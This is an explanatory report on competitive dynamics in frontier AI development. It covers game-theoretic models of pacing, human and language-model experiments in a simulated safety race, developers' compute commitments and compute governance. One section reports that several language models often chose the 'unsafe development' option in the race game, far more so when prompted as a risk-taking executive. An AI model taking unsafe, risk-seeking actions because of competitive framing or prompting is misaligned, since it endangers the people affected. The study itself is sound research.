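In the grim trigger model, a race brings low but steady earnings. A race to build dangerous technology may instead end everyone's earnings, which changes both the temptation to cheat and the willingness to retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh modeled this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), after the leaders of several companies had endorsed pacing.

Two companies each choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any moment. A company's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. The safety threshold is the highest level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, g, which is between 0 and 1, so the capability of a company at full speed eventually exceeds it.

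There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) rises or stays level as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, whichever was ahead. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing models remain too capable until safety catches up.

Until then, a company earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The constants α and β measure how much its own progress helps it and how much its rival's progress hurts it, and α is larger than β. The profits of two companies racing side by side therefore grow at the rate α − β, compared with only g(α − β) if they follow the safety threshold. The companies care only about profit. If they also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

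In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. For two companies level with each other at the threshold, racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and λ to the risk of losing them all. They do better by pacing together if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard varies with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

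A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. By slowing to the speed of the threshold for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader is better off slowing down even without cooperation. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

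| Effective hazard in the example | Is perpetual racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

In the top row, pacing fails because either company can guarantee itself the value of a race by racing, and it prefers that value to that of mutual restraint. If the companies also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only outcome from a level start at the threshold, even when they can base their choices on everything that has happened before. Disaster is then certain eventually, and the companies accept it because of the profits they expect to make first.

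The previous section left open whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In this model, the middle row is close to a stag hunt, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing from a level start is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit and racing only 0.34, so both companies prefer to pace. But one company can't bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is 0.1 ahead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately.

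The leader could lose little by slowing down first compared with what it could gain. If the rival slows down after catching up, the attempt is worth 0.370. Slowing down first therefore benefits the leader on average if it puts the chance of the rival doing so above roughly 17%. This threshold applies only to this example, but it shows why a credible signal from the follower could matter more than a large sacrifice by the leader.

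### What pacing looks like

Under pacing in this model, two companies that are level with each other race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are slightly past the threshold, they pause only until it catches up. When one company is ahead, the follower races at full speed, and the leader may keep going for a while before it slows down and lets the follower draw level. The leader therefore gives up its lead by holding back. If the follower also held back, the leader would have to wait longer and would have less reason to slow down.

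Companies that have gone too far past the threshold don't turn back, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth, with the risk continuing throughout. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other values, two level companies would no longer turn back once they had raced past the threshold for about a ninth of the average time to a disaster. An agreement that works at the threshold can therefore fail if the companies negotiate it only slightly later. Above the second cutoff, racing forever from every starting point is no longer an equilibrium, but companies that start far beyond the threshold still race.

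In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard, greater patience and faster safety progress all favor pacing. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies that spent more on safety raced harder because the danger was lower. Faster safety progress also reduces the risk from racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but its stronger effect is to let companies that pace grow almost as fast as companies that race. When the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, though, companies can still race even if safety progress is close to full speed.

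Mutual threats can sustain pacing too. If the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, both companies can credibly threaten to race forever after any breach, and pacing holds whenever each prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing. Patience matters only in how it affects that preference, because each company sees any breach immediately and can respond without delay. Threats can also support arrangements that are more profitable than pacing but more dangerous. Under some conditions, the companies do best by taking turns developing beyond the threshold, so an agreement between rivals is not necessarily safe.

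The model's cutoffs show roughly how much danger it would take for profit alone to favor pacing. A 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, is a hazard of about 1% a year if spread evenly. Companies that cared only about profit would then prefer to race if racing added more than about one percentage point a year to their growth. Gan's scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in 18 months, implies a hazard of about 92% a year. Racing would then have to multiply profits each year by about two and a half times as much as pacing would.

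By this calculation, profit-seeking companies could still fall in the top row of the table even if most people would consider the danger intolerable. The model also assumes that both companies know the hazard. If they disagree about it, the company with the lower estimate may race while the other is willing to pace.

### When the strongest models are hidden

Developers use their models internally before they release them, so rivals see only part of what a company can do. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that each model stays hidden for a fixed time, L, before deployment. A company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) by the time its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, because neither company can exceed full speed.

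If the effective hazard is below the first cutoff, companies don't pace at any lag, and if it is above the second, they can pace at every lag. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the lag L is short enough, at least when the hazard can't rise above the second cutoff. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last if the lag is at most 0.61 units of time. With a constant hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09, about a seventh as long. The units are arbitrary, but companies that see only a moderate advantage in pacing need to learn of a breach much sooner than companies that see a larger one.

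A longer lag turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would still prefer to pace, but neither can trust the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to an embedded evaluator (an outside tester with ongoing, employee-like access) such as METR. The commitment helps a company by making its own restraint believable. How well outsiders could detect a breach in practice is a separate question.

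The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. In practice, an AI system can speed up its developer's research from the day employees get access, so a secret lead could grow faster than L(1 − g). The Hugging Face break-in shows that an AI system can also do harm before its developer sells it.

### People in a simulated race

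Mathematical models assume that players calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests what people actually do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

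In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose the safe option and 2 points if they both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they tied.

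Players who won or tied risked a setback if they had made unsafe choices, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen unsafe, and half that for a player who had done so half the time. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants received a fixed £2 plus a bonus of at most £5.

These rules create a dilemma only at the two higher levels of risk. Two players who always choose safe can each expect 59 points, while two who always choose unsafe can each expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. But players have a strong incentive to cheat at every level. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win, and even at the highest risk it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about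 99.

After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect their play, but it didn't.

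The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, and it is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern no longer held after a player's own unsafe choice. Winners also chose unsafe more often than losers, but this is partly because unsafe choices move a player forward faster.

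A rival's last move mattered much more. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, controlling for the player's own last move and position. This association may not be purely causal, because each move depends on everything that came before, but it resembles the tit-for-tat behavior often found in experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People who match their rivals' moves can hold one another to a slower pace, but once one of them breaks it, the others tend to follow.

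### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 records of play from each of seven language models with the 340 human records from the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%.

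Players with similar averages behaved differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. The humans showed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas the humans' choices hardly changed with the risk. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for Claude Sonnet 5 and the humans, but for GPT-5-nano it was position in the race.

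Instructions had a far larger effect than any of this. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, adding competitors didn't steadily increase unsafe play in either of the two models tested. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is weak evidence about competition itself.

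Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't among the seven in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Five of the seven models in the main comparison were also small and inexpensive. The results are better evidence of how prompts and training shape a model's play than of how companies behave.

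### From small stakes to companies

The human experiment is more relevant to companies, but its percentages don't apply to them. A participant risked a few pounds, alone and anonymously, for about 20 minutes. An AI company risks billions of dollars, answers to investors, employees and governments, and will deal with the same rivals for years. The larger stakes might make its leaders more careful, but also less willing to give up a lead.

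Another difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only a player who had won or tied, and a player who fell behind kept the points already earned. In an AI catastrophe, the losers of the race would suffer too. Companies therefore have a reason for mutual restraint that the participants didn't have, but a careful company can't protect itself by accepting second place. Companies can also talk to each other and sign agreements, within the limits of the law, which the participants couldn't do.

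The experiment is better evidence about how restraint might break down. It suggests that competitors may slow down more when they see a rival hold back than when they are told of a risk, even a large one. If company leaders respond similarly, warnings will slow them less than proof that others have slowed. But participants saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. Companies have to judge a rival's restraint from public statements and released models, often months after the decisions that matter.

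## Why spending on compute is hard to slow

Even a developer that trusted its rivals to slow down would have to keep paying for chips it ordered earlier. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future purchases and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion in revenue, Anthropic would take about 13 years to earn that much.

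### From investor to chip

Developers raise money largely to pay for compute. When the Singaporean state investor GIC co-led a funding round for Anthropic, one use of the money given in the announcement was expanding compute to meet demand. A developer usually signs a contract with a cloud company, which fills a data center with chips and charges for their use. The cloud company buys the chips from firms such as Nvidia and AMD or, like Google and Amazon, designs its own.

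Some of the money AI developers spend on compute comes from suppliers that own shares in them. These suppliers have reason to want larger orders both as sellers and as shareholders. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and said it might add $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's computing services. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones in delivering compute. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity worth more than $20 billion.

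Chip purchases are still growing quickly. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

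Newer chips are also better at running agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. Developers use agents in their own research, so this growth increases how much research they can do as well as how much they can sell.

With growth this fast, total capacity would keep rising steeply even if purchases leveled off. If purchases had grown for years at the rate Epoch AI reports and then stayed flat from quarter to quarter, total capacity would still rise by about 80% over the following year, because recent purchases make up so much of the total.

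Cloud companies make many of these purchases. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They would then have to cover the difference from savings, borrowing or share sales. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share offering in October, according to a headline in Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). If a developer promises to slow down, a cloud company can still build capacity and rent it to someone else.

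### How orders bind later choices

Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile.

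Developers have to order compute early, partly because land, power and buildings must be secured before any chips are installed. The New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses with Amazon has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. By October 2026 Anthropic had arranged capacity worth $125 billion to $150 billion that would start only between 2028 and 2031, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

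Contracts commit developers to paying for these early orders. In September Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, and about 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The table combines the terms Reuters reported with later amounts for Google and SpaceX from Rijo and Forlini.

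| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Runs to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Runs to April 2036; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Runs to May 2033; Anthropic can cancel only after an uncured material breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases; neither side can cancel unless there is a default |
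| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Runs through 2029; largely cancelable on 90 days' notice |

Other agreements are also less firm. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier's need to find financing. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first 12 months. The $4.3 billion can't include a full year of payments to SpaceX, which are $1.25 billion a month according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), so next year's bill may be more flexible than it looks.

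Anthropic's spending on compute would probably keep rising for years even if it never signed another contract. Compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion. According to EconoTimes, it owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months from October 2026 and about $381 billion more from then to the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year over that later period. Some of these agreements are conditional. If all of the conditional ones fell in the later period and lapsed, the average would still be about $50 billion a year, more than twice the rate in the second quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped ordering compute in 2026, the main effect would therefore come in the 2030s.

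Suppliers' debts add to the pressure to keep chips in use. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave borrowed tens of billions of dollars assuming that demand would keep growing very fast, as Blodget writes in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026). They owe interest whether or not a developer goes ahead with a training run, so they need a paying user for every chip.

Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its bills. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It then raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over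 safety concerns*, 2026). Its new shareholders invested in a plan that depends on growth, and if a slowdown reduced sales, most of the bills would stay the same.

### What a developer can do with idle chips

When a training run stops, its chips can usually do something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company divides this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's software can assign work to several makes of chip across different clouds. Because contracts fix most of the cost of the chips, almost any use is better than leaving them idle.

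A developer that pauses training can use the freed compute to serve customers. Demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its supply, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. Extra sales during a pause would help pay for the next training run.

A pause could also save money quickly by reducing the need for short-term rentals. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. This spending was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. If a training run stopped, the company could move customers onto the chips the run would have used and let the short-term contracts expire. Its spending would fall, but the suppliers could rent the chips it gave up to other developers.

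Chips freed by a delay can also be used for experiments. Anthropic's postponement of its next model in November covered pretraining but let other research and development continue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. Under a promise that covers only a single pretraining run, a developer could also use the freed chips to train a smaller model or give an existing one more reinforcement learning.

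Finally, a developer can rent its chips to a rival, which leaves the industry's total compute unchanged. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. If a careful developer stopped training and rented its chips to a less careful one, frontier AI development could even become more dangerous.

These uses aren't perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs changed, it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them. Gan notes that compute built for training might also be poorly suited to a developer's needs after training ends.

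### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer that wants to do more safety research can take chips from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options over the same period of rapid progress as in the competition paper. Capability research starts with 50% of compute, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%.

Taking chips from customers doesn't delay new levels of capability, but taking them from capability research does. That delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each level, but the world also spends longer with the dangerous models it already has. Customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when the period ends.

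The usefulness of the released chips partly determines which source of compute removes more danger for each unit of service that customers lose. If customers can use all the chips, a delay deprives them of a lot of service, and the compute for safety should come from their share. If the chips can't serve customers, a delay deprives them of little, and capability research should give up some compute too. In Gan's example, the two sources are equally good at the margin if customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

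The answer also depends on research's initial share of compute. Above about 64%, each cut delays progress so little that a developer loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, even if customers can use all the released chips. Gan estimates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that is for safety or internal use, so capability research's share is uncertain, but the figure suggests that Anthropic should take compute for safety from capability research first.

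The chance of catastrophe could still fall substantially if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period and the developer did much of the extra safety research early. It would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder version of the scenario. These results depend on the assumption that safety research is very productive, which Gan derived from a forecast by the AI Futures Project. They also depend on there being only one developer, and a regulator who can see how it uses its chips and enforce rules on that use.

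### Whether investors punish caution

Investor pressure is a common explanation for developers' reluctance to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cited this pressure when Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in AI research, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on November 30, when it announced the waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining. They opened about 7% higher, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, the highest closing price since the listing, as 정 reported for the Korean news site iNews24 in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026). The company's market value rose by about $190 billion in a day.

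The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. Alphabet and the Nasdaq also rose that day, by 7.4% and 1.45%. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, which probably attracted bargain hunters. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which some investors may have taken as evidence of its models' capability. Investors may already have known about the delay, because another Radar Digital headline shows that Anthropic had disclosed a training delay of more than a month in October. Large moves are also normal for a newly listed company. The day after the debut, the shares fell 6% before trading opened, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

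The case is good evidence that a company can announce a delay without its shares tumbling, but weak evidence about a slowdown that would cost investors more. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the delay, and it did not cancel any chip orders in the announcement. Investors did seem to care about growth. When news of slower third-quarter growth came out in October, the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

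OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would postpone its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Altman's explanation suggests that he expected public shareholders to make caution harder, which supports the claim about investor pressure. But private investors who buy at that valuation also expect growth. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, since The New York Times reported that same day that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Postponing a listing also doesn't reduce training or chip purchases.

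Investors have little formal power over Anthropic's decisions. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the law requires the company to balance profit against its public purpose. Unhappy shareholders can sell, which would make it more expensive to raise money later, but Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, nearly twice what its commitments require it to pay in the following 12 months. The need for revenue to meet commitments due after that is probably a stronger reason to hurry than the daily share price.

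Investors can also slow AI development without meaning to make it safer. Blodget reported in October that interest rates were soaring and smaller cloud companies' shares were collapsing. The S&P 500 and Nasdaq then had their worst November since 2008, partly because of doubts about the returns on AI investment. Radar Digital notes that if suppliers can't borrow cheaply, some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered may arrive late or not at all. If spending on compute slows in 2027, expensive credit will be at least as plausible a cause as any safety commitment.

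### Commitments that leave investment alone

None of the safety commitments found so far limits investment in compute. The White House Accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September, doesn't even limit speed, as Gan points out. Amodei's proposals that month, described in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), covered outside evaluators, shared safety standards with limits on the rate of progress, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. In November, Anthropic postponed one training run and restricted what its researchers could do with new models.

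Meanwhile, Anthropic's commitment to buy compute from Google rose from $111.1 billion in the prospectus that Reuters saw in September to $121.3 billion in early November. This is consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, which allows training and technical progress to continue, and some of the extra compute may go to customers or safety research. But Anthropic will also have more compute whenever it decides to speed up again.

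Growing compute shortens the delay that a slowdown causes, because the slower developer reaches the later stages with more chips. In Gan's model, when a developer halves the share of its chips used for research, the period of rapid progress lasts 4.1 months longer if total compute doubles every six months. If total compute stayed constant, it would last 7.5 months longer.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its compute grows at the same rate, the company will have about 17% more after a six-week pause, so it can make the postponed training run that much larger without using a bigger share of its compute.

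A promise to buy fewer chips would reduce spending directly, but existing contracts would delay much of the effect, and cloud companies would have to join in. It could also leave less compute for safety research, which uses the same supply. A limit on how developers use their chips could start immediately and leave the contracts in place, provided that outsiders could check that developers complied.

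## How compute can be used to limit development

Outsiders can check a limit on compute more easily than most other promises about AI, because chips are physical objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to frontier progress: compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data are information, which people can copy or remember when they change jobs. A finished model is also easy to copy. One with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single disk drive.

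### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its chips. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips, often in one data center that uses a lot of power. A gigawatt-scale site also takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so others have time to notice it. Compute is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to ship chips and a cloud company can close an account, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips and calculating how many operations they perform.

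A few companies also dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. A government with authority over one of these companies can affect developers worldwide. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can therefore use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, and to influence who builds which systems and when.

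All of this makes compute easy to measure and withhold, but it doesn't make compute a good indicator of how dangerous a model is. The tools below work only as well as compute predicts capability.

### Counting the operations in a training run

During pretraining, a computer performs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. It needs two to predict the next token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters belong in the formula.

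PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes similar calculations in the European Commission's guidelines. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the formula. Another example uses hardware time, converting 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That implies about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half of the H100's peak speed.

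An inspector who has the figures can estimate the number of operations from the chip-hours and compare it with an estimate from the size of the model and its data. If the chip-hours imply far more operations, the developer either ran the chips inefficiently or used them for something it didn't declare.

At the speed in the Commission's example, 20,000 H100s would take about 85 days to complete the run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Using all of that capacity at the same efficiency, it would complete the run in about 27 hours.

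### Reporting thresholds and caps

The mildest tool is a duty to report large training runs. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model is well above this threshold, so its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A US executive order that is no longer in force set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

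*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this approach on the grounds that training compute is a guide to a model's loss, capabilities and risks, and that regulators don't need to measure it again after every round of fine-tuning. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, so a threshold can trigger checks before the model exists.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or 125-fold in three years. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass it within months, and the European Commission had not committed to updating it at the time. A training run on Colossus 2 could reach it in less than four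 hours. A reporting duty that covers so many models no longer singles out those at the frontier, and reporting slows a developer only if someone acts on the report.

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. If a developer has just finished the example model and its training runs grow fivefold a year, it would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half months. After that, its models could improve only through better methods, so the cap would limit how fast they progress.

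The cap would have to apply to all the compute that goes into a model. Otherwise a developer could train one model in several stages, each just below the limit. The cap also would not limit how many chips a company has, and the company could divide them among several capped runs, so the cap would probably reduce training much more than investment.

### Licenses for chips and for remote access

Governments can also decide who gets chips. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 it began judging license applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that they had safeguards against unauthorized remote access and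 that the US had enough of the chips.

Chinese developers could avoid these controls by renting chips in other countries. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule intended to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license to continue doing so. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,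 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, these would need about ten months to reach the EU's reporting threshold and more than six years to train the example model. A Chinese developer that stayed below the limit at a single data center could still run experiments and small models there but couldn't train a frontier model.

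### Monitoring built into chips

Exporters often can't tell where their chips end up or what users do with them. Engineers could build monitoring into the chips. To check a chip's location, a server would send it a challenge that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less would show that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A chip could also keep a tamper-resistant count of its operations, or stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator issues a new code.

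An owner with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to try to defeat such features. Chips already in use may also lack them, but that problem would shrink quickly while the market is growing. If the computing power of chips sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips would make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so requiring the features in new chips would cover most of the world's compute within about a year.

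### What chip controls have done to Chinese developers

The best evidence that limiting compute slows a developer is a forecast about the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects a major model would take a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

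This forecast comes from people whose company would benefit if the US relaxed its rules. It also describes a complete loss of overseas compute, a much harsher restriction than any frontier developer has proposed for itself. Even if the forecast is right, the pace of Moonshot's progress may not halve, because researchers would have twice as long to improve their methods between releases, so each new model might be a bigger step.

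Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. The same person said that the new restrictions on compute could delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

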